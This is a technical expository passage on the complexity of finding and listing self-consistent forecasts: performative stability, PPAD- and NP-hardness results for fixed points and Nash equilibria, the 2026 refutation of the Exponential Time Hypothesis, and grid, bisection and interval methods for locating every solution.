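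Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng later determined the exact growth rate of the number of submissions needed in the worst case, which is (K/ε)ᵈ⁻¹ when d is fixed and ε is small. Trying every point of a suitable grid takes about (K/ε)ᵈ submissions, so the best possible method saves only about one factor of K/ε in the worst case. With three outcomes, and therefore two dimensions, ten times the precision requires about ten times as many submissions. For a single event, bisection needs only three or four more submissions to become ten times as precise.

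The computation is still small for three outcomes, but it is a serious problem for an oracle that forecasts fifty related events together, unless some known property of f rules out such tubes.

### Feedback just above the threshold

Anagnostides and colleagues ask how strongly people must react before a self-consistent forecast becomes hard to find. In their setting, a company trains a model with adjustable parameters, such as a credit-scoring formula, and deploys it. People change their behavior in response, which changes the data. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own deployment produces. The natural way to look for one is to retrain on the new data, deploy again and repeat.

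They measure feedback strength by the ratio ρ = Lβ/α. Here L is how far the data move when the model changes by one unit, and β is how much the slope of the loss changes when the data or the model change. The least curvature of the loss is α, and the more curved the loss is, the less the best model moves when the data change. With squared error, α and β are both 1, so ρ equals L. If the model's parameters are the announced probabilities, retraining is the repeated correction described earlier, and a stable model is a self-consistent forecast.

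When ρ is below 1, retraining converges, just as repeated correction does when L is below 1. At ρ = 1, retraining can fail to converge. For example, if f(p) = 1 − p, a city that starts at 0.3 alternates between 0.3 and 0.7 forever.

The ellipsoid method can find a self-consistent forecast even where retraining fails, provided f never increases the straight-line distance between two forecasts. Since f leaves a self-consistent forecast q unchanged, f(p) must be at least as close to q as p is. Every solution therefore lies on the same side as f(p) of the flat boundary that passes through p at right angles to the displacement from p to f(p). After each submission, the oracle can discard the other side. The ellipsoid method uses these cuts much as bisection uses signs, and its running time grows only moderately with the number of parameters and the number of digits of precision.

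Above 1 the picture changes abruptly. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable model within a tolerance ε is PPAD-complete even when

ρ ≤ 1 + ε/0.0147.

(Their tolerance limits how much better than the chosen model any other permitted model could appear, judging by the slope of the loss at the chosen one. It is closely related to displacement.) The constant comes from combining a result on linear problems over a cube with the precision that *Pure-Circuit* and related work established. The theorem holds even when the loss is squared error and the data depend on the model through a straight-line formula.

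| Feedback strength ρ | Cost of finding a stable model within ε |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | Retraining works, with a number of rounds that grows like 1/(1 − ρ) |
| Exactly 1 | Retraining can cycle, but the ellipsoid method is efficient |
| Up to 1 plus a multiple of ε⁴ | An extension of the ellipsoid method is efficient |
| Up to 1 plus a multiple of ε | A 2025 method by Jelena Diakonikolas takes time polynomial in 1/ε |
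| 1 + 68ε | PPAD-complete in the worst case |

Anagnostides and colleagues also developed the efficient algorithm for feedback strengths just above 1. Its running time depends on the number of digits in ε, whereas Diakonikolas's method slows down in proportion to some power of 1/ε. But the faster algorithm works only with much weaker feedback. The feedback strength can exceed 1 only by an amount on the order of ε⁴, which is one hundred-millionth for a tolerance of 0.01.

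The phrase "hard just above 1" can mislead, because the tolerance shrinks along with the excess. Take any hard map T and a small number λ, and define

g(x) = (1 − λ)x + λT(x).

The map g has the same solutions as T, but every displacement is λ times as large, and its Lipschitz constant is close to 1. Finding a forecast with displacement λε under g is exactly as hard as finding one with displacement ε under T. So the hard cases with a Lipschitz constant near 1 are strongly reacting audiences diluted with people who make any forecast come true. If λ is 0.01, no probability in any forecast is wrong by more than 0.01, and a reader who tolerates errors of that size could accept the first forecast the oracle tried. For a fixed tolerance of 0.01, the theorem proves hardness only when ρ is at least 1.68.

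The same dilution gives a bound on retraining calls. Each call under g reveals as much as one submission under T, so the 1989 theorem applies. Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that any algorithm that learns about the audience only through retraining can need a number of calls that grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a fixed tolerance.

A company could try to force ρ below 1 by adding a penalty that raises α and pulls the model towards a default. According to the paper, this can destroy the meaningful solutions, much as the founder lost her two good forecasts when fewer people listened to the oracle.

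All these results concern the worst case. The complexity of finding a stable model is still an open question when people change their behaviour only to get a better classification, at a fixed cost to themselves. Anagnostides and colleagues suspect that this case may be easier.

### Why a straight-line response can still be hard

Finding a self-consistent forecast can be PPAD-hard even with a straight-line formula, although it is easy for a linear map of the simplex to itself. The linear map is easy because it sends every forecast to another valid forecast, so a single set of equations describes it everywhere. In the hard problem, the formula can give values outside the permitted range, and the best permitted model is then the nearest one on the boundary.

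Limits on the outcome can add solutions even when there is only one event. Suppose the formula is 3p − 1, but the outcome can't go below 0 or above 1. The straight line has one solution, p = 0.5, and the limits add two more, p = 0 and p = 1. An announcement of 0 gives −1, which the lower limit raises to 0, and an announcement of 1 gives 2, which the upper limit reduces to 1.

Each of the d events can have a probability stuck at 0, stuck at 1 or somewhere in between. Given the right combination, the oracle would only have to solve linear equations. But there are 3ᵈ combinations, about 3.5 billion for twenty events, and changing one event's probability can push others onto or off their limits. Real audiences have limits like these, for example when a startup has already raised all the money it can use. The same can happen with forecasts on the simplex if the response is a straight line only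 until some probability reaches 0.

In two dimensions, the search is PPAD-hard only when the tolerance is exponentially small. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that, at such tolerances, it is PPAD-hard for general continuous maps on any reasonable convex region, including a triangle, so the hardness doesn't come from the shape of the cube.

### Why lotteries are easier

Perdomo's randomised forecasts, by contrast, can be computed efficiently for any response map, even one with jumps. This is consistent with the hardness results because his forecasts only have to be right on average. Finding a single forecast with small displacement is a different problem, and it has no solution for the distancing law.

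Lotteries also help explain why the difficulty begins at ρ = 1. For any continuous map, a 2025 method by Brian Zhang and colleagues efficiently computes a lottery over forecasts whose displacements, on average, don't pull towards any particular forecast. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if ρ is at most 1, the average of the forecasts in this lottery is itself nearly self-consistent. Their algorithm for ρ slightly above 1 relies on this staying roughly true. This no longer holds with stronger feedback. For example, an equal lottery between the founder's forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 has no displacement at all, but its average, 0.5, is not self-consistent.

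### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many estimates of how long a computation must take rest on unproved hypotheses, and a famous one fell in October 2026. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerned 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each involve up to three yes-or-no variables. It said that the time required grows exponentially with the number of variables n. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it with algorithms that, as Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, report, run in time

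2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The saving is small. For a million variables, if we ignore the constant hidden by the O, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 970,000. *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle, 2026) extends the same saving to every problem whose proposed solutions a machine can check, with n replaced by the time the check takes.

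Most of the results about self-consistent forecasts never depended on ETH.

| Result | What it assumes | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Some maps have no computable solution | Nothing unproved | None |
| Some searches need exponentially many submissions | Nothing unproved | None |
| PPAD-complete searches have no polynomial-time method | PPAD is not easy | None |
| Rough two-player equilibria need more than polynomial time | A version of ETH for PPAD | None directly |
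| Rough two-player equilibria with a high total payoff need more than polynomial time | ETH itself | The result needs a new assumption |

The assumption behind the last row can be replaced. Brunner and colleagues propose going back to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which says that no algorithm for 3-SAT can reduce the exponent from n to a smaller power of n, such as n^0.99. The October algorithms are consistent with this hypothesis, but a polynomial-time method for the equilibria in that row would violate it by solving 3-SAT in roughly 2^√n time, far faster than they do.

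The PPAD version of ETH is the assumption that End-of-Line takes exponential time in the size of the two programs. Aviad Rubinstein used this assumption in 2016 to show that for some fixed tolerance, finding an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with n actions each takes roughly n^(log n) time. For a thousand actions that is about 10³⁰ steps, and a known algorithm nearly matches this bound. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of bound to every fixed tolerance below the trivial one, if the game has enough players. It also notes that the 3-SAT algorithms don't directly contradict the PPAD hypothesis, because the hypothesis in its original form already allows savings by powers of log n in the exponent.

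*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) states the hypothesis in a strict form, without that allowance, in which the exponent is proportional to the size of the instance. If size means the number of logic gates in the two programs, the strict form is now false, because one can write the condition "this point is another end of a path" as a 3-SAT problem whose size is proportional to the number of gates, and then apply the new algorithms. This matters little for the paper's bound on equilibria, which also follows from the original form. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) keeps the allowance. It also relies on a second conjecture, called PCP for PPAD, that the search stays hard even if a fixed fraction of the players may be far from satisfied. OpenAI has since proved that conjecture, as Deng and colleagues mention.

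Apart from this slight gain, no faster general algorithm for PPAD appears to have come out by early December 2026. Progress on approximate equilibria has been gradual. In two-player games with payoffs between 0 and 1, the best polynomial-time algorithm used to guarantee that no player could gain more than 1/3 by deviating. This year that bound fell to about 0.31, which is still far from one percentage point.

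Cryptography provides separate evidence that PPAD is hard. In 2022 cryptographers proved that a fast algorithm for it would break at least one of two standard assumptions. One of these, learning with errors, underlies much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers. *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail* (2026) covers a problem within PPAD, finding fixed points of maps in which raising an input never lowers any output. If an audience responds to forecasts in this way, a higher probability for one startup never hurts another. Even this problem has no polynomial-time algorithm unless the cryptographic assumptions are wrong.

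## Why finding all of them is harder than finding one

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a self-consistent forecast for any continuous response map, but not a second one. Once an oracle has found 0.1 for the founder, it still has to determine whether any other forecast would come true. PPAD covers searches that always have a solution, but a question whose answer may be "no" can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a machine can check quickly. No NP-hard problem can be solved in polynomial time unless P equals NP.

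### A second equilibrium

The oldest results of this kind concern Nash equilibria, which are self-consistent forecasts of how the players in a game will act. Gilboa and Zemel (1989), in *Nash and Correlated Equilibria*, start from the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a network of people contains k people who all know one another. They turn the network into a two-player game in which each player can name a person. If such a group exists, it is an equilibrium for both players to name members of it at random, and each player then earns a certain average payoff r.

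Gilboa and Zemel then give each player a safe option that always pays r. If only one player takes it, the other suffers a large loss, so both taking it is an equilibrium. That equilibrium is easy to find. A second one exists exactly when the network contains the k people, so deciding whether the first is the only one is NP-hard.

They prove the same for questions that someone choosing an equilibrium would naturally ask, such as whether any equilibrium gives every player at least a given payoff. The founder would ask whether any self-consistent forecast gives her at least a 0.7 chance.

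Most of these questions become easy for correlated equilibria, in which a mediator randomly picks a combination of actions and privately tells each player which action to take. Linear inequalities define the set of correlated equilibria, so linear programming can find the best one or check that there is only one. But the mediator sends each player a separate message, whereas everyone reads the same public forecast.

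### Counting equilibria and finding the best one

*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) turns a list of conditions on n yes-or-no variables, such as "x₁ is true or x₂ is false", into a two-player game. The game has one equilibrium for each way of satisfying the whole list, plus one more. Conitzer and Sandholm later changed the payoffs in *New Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria*, and that version works as follows.

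A player can state a value for one variable, challenge a variable, challenge a condition, or stay out. Two players whose statements don't contradict each other get n − 1 each. A player who challenges a condition gets 0 if the other player's statement satisfies it and n otherwise. Suppose both players choose at random among n statements that together give every variable a value. If those values satisfy every condition, any challenge to a condition fails at least one time in n, so the challenger gets at most n − 1 on average and nobody gains by challenging. If the values violate a condition, a player who challenges it always gets n, so the players would switch. Challenges to variables similarly prevent the players from leaving any variable without a value. If both players stay out, each gets a tiny payoff ε, and a player who did anything else would get 0, so this is always an equilibrium.

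The conditions "x₁ is true or x₂ is false" and "x₁ is false or x₂ is true" hold when x₁ and x₂ are either both true or both false, so the game has three equilibria.

Such a game has one more equilibrium than the list of conditions has solutions, so counting its equilibria is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. Counting connected groups of equilibria instead, as one might do with a continuum, is no easier, because each equilibrium in these games is a separate group.

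The payoffs matter more to a person who has to choose. Every equilibrium that satisfies the conditions has a payoff of n − 1, while the obvious one has a payoff close to zero. A fast method that always found an equilibrium close to the best would therefore also show whether the conditions have a solution. So an oracle could face the same difficulty even if it searched only for the best self-consistent forecast by the person's standard, instead of listing them all.

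Ruling out another equilibrium remains hard even after several have been found. Bilò and Mavronicolas (2019), in *The Complexity of Computational Problems about Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Win-Lose Games*, prove that for any fixed k it is NP-hard to decide whether a game has at least k + 1 equilibria, even if every payoff is 0 or 1. Their proof constructs a game with exactly k known equilibria, where the existence of any others depends on a list of conditions.

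They also show that it is hard to decide whether the number of equilibria is odd or even. The number is almost always odd, as noted earlier, but Conitzer and Sandholm's construction produces some of the rare exceptions. For example, a list of conditions with exactly one solution gives their game two equilibria. These proofs don't settle how hard typical games are.

### Polynomial equations

A two-player game whose payoffs are fractions always has an equilibrium that can be written in fractions of manageable length, which a machine can check. With three players, the only equilibrium may involve irrational numbers. The natural complexity class for these questions is ∃ℝ, named after the existential theory of the reals. It contains every problem that can be translated into whether some polynomial equations and inequalities have a solution in real numbers, including every problem in NP. *The Existential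 Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024), a catalogue of the hardest problems in ∃ℝ, includes deciding whether a three-player game has a second equilibrium. *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* (Berthelsen and Hansen, 2020) shows that such questions are just as hard when one player's gain is always the others' loss, except where they become trivial.

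In *Fixed Points, Nash Equilibria, and the Existential Theory of the Reals*, Schaefer and Štefankovič prove a similar result directly about maps. They ask whether a polynomial map from a box to itself has a fixed point in a box half as wide at the centre. If the coordinates are the probabilities of separate events, the question is whether some self-consistent forecast gives every event a probability between 1/4 and 3/4. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point somewhere in the large box but not in the small one. Deciding whether the small box contains one is among the hardest problems in ∃ℝ when the number of events can grow. For a fixed number of events, such as one or two, they note that a polynomial-time method exists.

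From 1988 until this autumn, the best general upper bound was that a computer can solve every problem in ∃ℝ with a reasonable amount of memory, though perhaps not in a reasonable time. *∃ℝ ⊆ CH* (Meiburg, 2026) presents a proof that ∃ℝ lies in the counting hierarchy, a smaller class of problems that a machine could solve quickly if it were given the answers to counting questions nested to a fixed depth. ChatGPT wrote almost all of the proof. The paper also bounds the difficulty of counting real solutions. OpenAI published a similar proof in October. Neither proof gives a fast method, since the counting hierarchy contains all of NP.

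### From players to readers

Gilboa and Zemel mention players who read their equilibrium in a "game theory guide", which is close to reading a public forecast. To apply the hardness results to forecasts, we need a response map whose self-consistent forecasts are exactly the equilibria. John Nash gave one in a 1951 proof that equilibria exist.

Conitzer and Sandholm's game treats both players alike, and in each of its equilibria they both behave in the same way. We can therefore imagine a large crowd whose members meet in random pairs to play it, and a forecast p that gives the share of the crowd choosing each option. Let gᵢ be how much more option i would pay than the crowd's average payoff if everyone behaved as forecast, or 0 if it wouldn't pay more. Nash's map is then

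fᵢ(p) = (pᵢ + gᵢ) / (1 + g₁ + … + gₘ),

where m is the number of options. If p is an equilibrium, no option beats the average, so every gain is 0 and f(p) = p. For the converse, suppose f(p) = p. The options in use can't all pay more than their own average, so at least one of them has a gain of 0. For that option the formula gives pᵢ = pᵢ / (1 + g₁ + … + gₘ), which is possible only if the gains add up to 0. So no option beats the average, and p is an equilibrium. Hansen and Nie (2026), in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria*, use the same formula and argument with a different definition of the gains.

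In the example with two conditions, suppose the forecast is that half the crowd will state "x₁ is true" and the other half "x₂ is false". This violates the second condition. Challenging that condition would give a payoff of 2, compared with an average of 1, so half the crowd actually makes the challenge and a quarter makes each of the forecast statements. If the forecast is instead that half will state "x₁ is true" and half "x₂ is true", nobody can gain by acting differently and the forecast comes true. Since f has a short formula, it is NP-hard to decide whether a response map given by such a formula has a second self-consistent forecast.

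This describes real readers only if they believe the forecast and know each option's payoff. They must also switch gradually, in numbers that grow with the gain, instead of all rushing to the best option. When several options have the same payoff, readers must divide themselves among those options exactly as forecast. This last assumption is the least plausible. When half the crowd states "x₁ is true" and half states "x₂ is true", staying out has the same payoff, and nobody has a reason to keep the shares at one half. If readers drifted towards a favourite among equally good options, the hidden forecasts would no longer come true, and perhaps only the obvious one would be left.

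The hardness doesn't depend on games, because every continuous map from the simplex to itself is the response map of some imaginable audience. The dilution that Anagnostides and colleagues use keeps the same solutions, so deciding whether there is a second solution is NP-hard even for Lipschitz constants barely above 1. The results do assume that the audience could be any that a short formula describes. Real audiences may be much less varied, but someone would have to show this for the audience in question.

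### A pair of solutions between two tests

So far the oracle has had a formula for f. If it can only test forecasts one at a time, it can't be sure of finding every solution, even for a single event. Suppose it tests all 101 whole percentages and gets 0.3 each time. A flat response would give these results, with one self-consistent forecast at 0.3. But so would a curve that rises to 0.8 between 0.70 and 0.71 and drops back, and that curve crosses the diagonal twice more. More tests make the gaps narrower, but a narrower spike could still fit between them. Bisection quickly finds one self-consistent forecast, but no finite number of tests can prove that there isn't another.

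The oracle can rule out such spikes if it knows how steep the curve can be. Write D(p) for the displacement f(p) − p, and suppose its slope never exceeds K in either direction. Then a forecast a must be at least |D(a)|/K away from any solution, since the displacement can't get to zero sooner. The same is true of a second forecast b. If a solution lay between a and b, which are a distance h apart, its distances from the two would add up to h, and so

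|D(a)| + |D(b)| ≤ Kh.

If the displacements have the same sign and their sizes add up to more than Kh, no solution lies between the two forecasts. If they have opposite signs, a solution must lie between them. In the example, the displacements at 0.70 and 0.71 are −0.40 and −0.41, so a pair of solutions hidden between them would need a slope of at least 81 somewhere. At that slope, moving the forecast by a tenth of a percentage point would move the outcome by about eight points. A crowd is unlikely to react that strongly, but an institution with a sharp threshold could.

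If f has Lipschitz constant L, then K = 1 + L always works. For the founder's curve we can use a smaller value, because the slope of her displacement stays between −0.85 and 0.85.

| Forecasts tested | Displacements | Sum of sizes | Kh | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.5 | −0.092, −0.083 | 0.175 | 0.085 | No solution between them |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | −0.058, −0.026 | 0.084 | 0.085 | Undecided, though there is none |
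| 0.75 and 0.95 | −0.011, −0.017 | 0.028 | 0.170 | Undecided, and there are two |
| 0.85 and 0.86 | +0.0046, +0.0045 | 0.0092 | 0.0085 | No solution between them |

Narrower gaps can settle the second row. In the third row, both good forecasts, 0.8 and 0.9, lie between two tests that gave negative displacements. An oracle that wrongly assumed K = 0.1 would compare 0.028 with 0.02, rule out that gap, and remove both forecasts from the founder's list with what looked like a proof.

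K can't be inferred from the tests. Between 0.75 and 0.95 the displacement changes by only 0.006, which suggests a slope of 0.03, far below the true maximum. Any limit on K has to come from knowing the audience, such as how many people could change their minds over one percentage point. Errors in the estimated displacement also weaken the test. If each value may be wrong by e, the sum has to exceed Kh + 2e. With an error of 0.005, even the last row of the table would be undecided.

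### When the curve only touches the diagonal

Suppose we lower the founder's curve just enough to merge her two upper solutions into one, near 0.853. The displacement is zero there and negative on both sides, so the oracle can't confirm the solution from a change of sign. No choice of tests can rule out a gap around that forecast either, because the gap contains a solution.

Narrowing the gap makes matters worse. Near 0.853, the displacement is roughly −1.9 times the squared distance from the solution. For a gap of 0.01 centred there, the sizes of the displacement at the two ends add up to about 0.0001, while Kh is 0.0085. For a gap of 0.001, the sum is about a millionth and Kh is 0.00085. Each time the gap shrinks tenfold, Kh shrinks tenfold but the sum shrinks a hundredfold, so an oracle that kept narrowing the gap would never finish.

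At an ordinary crossing, opposite signs at the two ends of a gap show that it contains at least one solution, and if the displacement keeps falling or keeps rising throughout the gap, there is only one. Where the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, the displacement changes direction. If we lowered the curve by a millionth, there would be no solution there, and the test would succeed once the gaps had shrunk to about two millionths. If we raised it by a millionth, there would be two solutions.

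An exact formula for f can help the oracle distinguish touching from a near miss. Schaefer and Štefankovič quote a bound on how close to zero a polynomial can come if it stays positive. For a degree-four polynomial in one variable, with whole-number coefficients of at most 14 binary digits, the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁹² on the range from 0 to 1, and a computer can work to that precision. With ten variables, the same bound requires about 47 million decimal digits. If the oracle has only an estimate of f, extra digits don't help, because the estimate's errors are far larger than the differences the oracle would need to detect.

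### Proving that a list is complete

The oracle can check that 0.9 belongs on the founder's list by computing f(0.9) once, but to check that the list is complete, it has to show that every forecast between 0 and 1 that isn't on the list would be wrong. In general, there may be no short proof of this. Gilboa and Zemel's result on two-player games implies that, unless NP equals coNP, some games with a single equilibrium have no short proof that it is the only one. coNP is the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs, and most computer scientists doubt that it equals NP.

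The tests can provide the proof for one event if K is trustworthy, except where the curve touches the diagonal or comes too close to it. With several events, a test rules out every forecast within |D(p)|/K of p. If K is 1 and no probability in any forecast is off by more than 0.1, each test rules out at most a cube with sides of 0.2. Covering all the forecasts for ten events would then take at least 5¹⁰ tests, or nearly ten million.

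None of this shows that a particular forecast is hard to compute. Conitzer and Sandholm point out that some algorithms for finding an equilibrium take exponential time on certain games but are often quite fast in practice. The founder's question concerns one event and a smooth curve, and with Heitzig's formula anyone can show that her list has exactly three entries. But an easy search doesn't prove that a list is complete. If an oracle working from an estimate gives her 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, it should tell her whether it has ruled out every other forecast or has only failed to find another. If it has ruled them out, it should also tell her for what K and what error.

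## Listing the self-consistent forecasts approximately

An oracle with an estimate of the response map f can use a short procedure to list the self-consistent forecasts for a single event. With several outcomes, it needs other methods, and most of these either don't guarantee a complete list or become very slow as the number of outcomes grows.

### A procedure for one event

The procedure uses the displacement and a limit K on how steep it can be.

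1. Compute the displacement at evenly spaced forecasts, including 0 and 1.
2. Mark every gap where the displacement has opposite signs at the two ends. Each marked gap contains at least one solution.
3. Bisect each marked gap until it is narrow enough to report.
4. Apply the exclusion test to everything else. A gap of width h contains no solution if the displacements at its ends have the same sign and their sizes add up to more than Kh. If a gap fails the test, split it and try again.
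5. Stop at some chosen width, and report the solutions together with any ranges that the test couldn't exclude.

Bisection finds only one solution in each marked gap, which might contain three. Step 4 therefore has to cover the halves that bisection discards.

Suppose the oracle tests 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for the founder. The displacements are +0.050, −0.065, −0.083, −0.011 and −0.050. The sign changes only between 0 and 0.25, and bisection there leads to 0.1. An oracle that stopped after step 3 would give the founder only this bleak forecast. Step 4 shows that the search isn't finished, because the other three gaps could still contain self-consistent forecasts. With the founder's K of 0.85, ruling out a gap requires the sizes of the displacements at its two ends to add up to more than 0.2125, and none of the three sums is above 0.149.

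If the oracle instead tests 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, it finds all three solutions. The sizes now have to add up to more than 0.085.

| Gap | Displacements | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.15 | +0.025, −0.025 | Contains a solution |
| 0.15 to 0.25 | −0.025, −0.065 | No solution |
| Four gaps from 0.25 to 0.65 | All from −0.042 to −0.090 | No solution |
| 0.65 to 0.75 | −0.042, −0.011 | Undecided |
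| 0.75 to 0.85 | −0.011, +0.005 | Contains a solution |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | +0.005, −0.017 | Contains a solution |

This grid works because one of its forecasts, 0.85, lies between the two upper solutions. Any grid with steps smaller than 0.1 would also have a forecast between them, but the distance between solutions can't be known in advance. The midpoints of the three marked gaps happen to be the exact solutions, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, so bisection ends at once. Otherwise, seven halvings would narrow each gap to less than 0.001.

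The oracle can check for other solutions by testing at 0 and 1 as well, then using smaller steps wherever it hasn't ruled out a solution.

| Step | New tests | Ranges that may still contain solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 0.05–0.15, 0.65–0.95 |
| 0.01 | 36 | 0.09–0.11, 0.78–0.84, 0.87–0.92 |
| 0.001 | 117 | 0.099–0.101, 0.797–0.803, 0.898–0.902 |

After 165 tests, the oracle has ruled out any self-consistent forecasts outside three narrow ranges. A full grid with steps of 0.001 would have taken 1,001 tests. K alone doesn't guarantee that each range contains only one solution, but any others would be less than one percentage point from the one the oracle found, so the difference would hardly matter to the founder.

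The oracle can check that a range contains only one self-consistent forecast if it has a bound on how quickly the displacement's slope changes. In the founder's case, the slope changes by at most 0.08 per percentage point, so it can change by at most 0.05 between 0.797 and 0.803. It averages 0.165 over that range, so it is always positive there and the displacement is zero only once. The same argument works for the other two ranges.

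### What a tolerance lets in

If the estimated displacement may be wrong by up to e, the threshold in the exclusion test is Kh + 2e, and smaller steps reduce only Kh. So the oracle can't exclude a forecast whose estimated displacement is e or less, however fine the grid is. It has to list whole bands of forecasts, the same ones it would get by accepting every forecast with a displacement of at most e. The bands for the founder's exact curve are as follows.

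| Tolerance | Forecasts listed |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.098–0.102, 0.794–0.806, 0.895–0.905 |
| 0.004 | 0.092–0.108, 0.779–0.834, 0.871–0.916 |
| 0.005 | 0.090–0.110, 0.774–0.920 |
| 0.01 | 0.080–0.120, 0.754–0.934 |

With a tolerance of 0.005, the list has a small interval around 0.1 and a band from about 0.77 to 0.92. This band is two bands that merge once the tolerance passes 0.0046, the highest displacement between 0.8 and 0.9. The list includes 15 whole-percentage forecasts, which are 0.10 and everything from 0.78 to 0.91. Twelve of them are false positives, since only three forecasts are exactly self-consistent.

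These false positives do little harm if the oracle announces one number and stops, because each is wrong by at most half a percentage point. They matter more if somebody later revises the forecast, because repeated correction moves a forecast of 0.78 down to 0.1 and one of 0.82 up to 0.9, although both are in the same band. The middle of the band, about 0.85, isn't a solution. So the oracle should report the two ends of each band and any solutions it has located inside, rather than one forecast from it.

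If the tolerance is at least Kh/2, the oracle may list false positives, but it will also list a forecast within h/2 of every solution. This is because every solution is within h/2 of some forecast on the grid, and that forecast has a displacement of at most Kh/2. For the founder and a grid of whole percentages, Kh/2 is 0.00425, so a tolerance of 0.005 is enough. With steps of 0.25, the tolerance would have to be 0.106, and the oracle would list every forecast it tested.

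A tolerance also protects against the error that removed the founder's two good forecasts from the list. Even if the estimated curve is too low by 0.005, a list with a tolerance of 0.005 still includes every forecast from 0.08 to 0.1 and from 0.8 to 0.9.

### What repeated updating misses

Repeated correction is a simpler search. It moves the founder's forecast to 0.1 from any start below 0.8 and to 0.9 from any start above 0.8. If the oracle chose starting points evenly from 0 to 1, about 80% of its searches would end at 0.1 and 20% at 0.9. None would find 0.8 unless it started exactly there, so more starts wouldn't help the oracle find it.

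Stuart Armstrong observed the same thing in a simulation. A simple learner forecasts a number from −5 to 5, and the outcome varies randomly around an average that depends on the forecast. That average equals the forecast at −2, which is unstable, and at 4, which is stable. The learner starts with a random forecast and then announces the average of all the outcomes it has seen. In 69.3% of 1,000 runs it reached 4. In the rest it got stuck at −5, the lowest forecast allowed, although the average outcome there is −8. Starting points above −2 make up 70% of the range, so most runs probably ended on the side where they began. The learner never settled at −2, although that solution is more accurate, with an expected squared error of 1 compared with 16 at 4.

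Armstrong also tried a learner that tests a fixed list of forecasts and keeps the one with the smallest average squared error. With a list of 11 whole numbers, it chose −2 in 50.3% of runs and −3 in the others. A forecast of −3 isn't self-consistent, because it always leads to −4, but its squared error is 1, the same as the error from random variation at −2. With 101 forecasts in steps of 0.1, the learner always chose 2.5. Armstrong had designed 2.5 to be a cheating solution, where the forecast comes exactly true because it manipulates people or the set-up. This solution works only in a tiny range around 2.5, so the shorter list didn't include it.

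An oracle can find the founder's unstable forecast by subtracting the displacement at each update instead of adding it. From 0.5, the forecast would go to 0.58, 0.65 and 0.69 and eventually reach 0.8, and from 0.85 it would fall slowly to 0.8. Together, the two kinds of updating find all three solutions.

With more outcomes, ordinary and reversed updating can both miss some self-consistent forecasts. The example of two firms choosing among three technical standards has seven. Ordinary updating finds the three where one standard is nearly certain, and reversed updating finds the one that gives each standard a third. The other three are near an even split between two standards. Both methods miss these because ordinary updating moves away from them in one direction and reversed updating moves away in another.

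### Starting from both ends

Updating is much more informative if f is increasing, meaning that a higher forecast never lowers the real probability. The founder's map has this property. Let q be any self-consistent forecast. Since 0 is at most q, f(0) is at most f(q), which is q. Repeating the argument shows that a sequence starting at 0 never rises above q, and the same reasoning shows that a sequence starting at 1 never falls below it.

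For the founder, the lower sequence rises from 0 through 0.05, 0.075, 0.088 and 0.094 towards 0.1, and the upper one falls from 1 through 0.95, 0.933, 0.923 and 0.917 towards 0.9. Every self-consistent forecast therefore lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and both limits are themselves self-consistent forecasts. If the two sequences had the same limit, there would be only one self-consistent forecast.

The oracle can learn more by starting in between. If p leads to a lower value f(p), any solution below p must also be at or below f(p), so there is no solution between the two. For example, 0.5 leads to 0.417, which rules out everything above 0.417 and up to 0.5. A sequence that falls from 0.799 to 0.1 rules out every forecast between those values, as does one that rises from 0.801 to 0.9. Together with the two sequences from the ends, these cover the whole scale except a range of 0.002 around 0.8 and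 the tiny distances by which the sequences stop short of their limits. The argument doesn't require a limit K on the slope, but someone must establish that f is increasing, which a finite number of tests can't do.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem generalises this idea and guarantees a smallest and a largest solution even when f jumps upward. Heitzig notes that the same mathematics gives the highest and lowest equilibria of supermodular games, in which each player has more reason to raise an action when the others raise theirs. If an oracle forecasts several events, and raising one forecast never lowers any event's real probability, the oracle can iterate once from all probabilities at 0 and once from all at 1. The two limits are opposite corners of a box that contains every solution, but many solutions may lie inside it.

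This doesn't work when people react against a forecast. On the ring road, a forecast of 0 leads to 0.8, which is already above the only self-consistent forecast, 0.5. It also doesn't apply directly to probabilities that must add up to 1, because raising one means lowering another.

### Interval subdivision

With several outcomes, the oracle can test a whole box of forecasts at once by using interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose the founder's forecast p is between 0.3 and 0.6. Then p − 0.1 is between 0.2 and 0.5, p − 0.8 is between −0.5 and −0.2, and p − 0.9 is between −0.6 and −0.3. Putting these ranges into Heitzig's formula shows that the displacement is between −0.292 and −0.016. Since it can't be zero, no forecast in the interval is self-consistent, and the oracle can rule them all out with a single calculation.

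The computed range depends on how we write the formula. If we multiply out the brackets first, the same calculation gives a range from −0.64 to +0.50, which includes zero and so rules out nothing. The true range is only −0.092 to −0.058. Interval arithmetic treats each appearance of p as if it could vary separately, so the longer formula, in which p appears more often, gives a much wider range.

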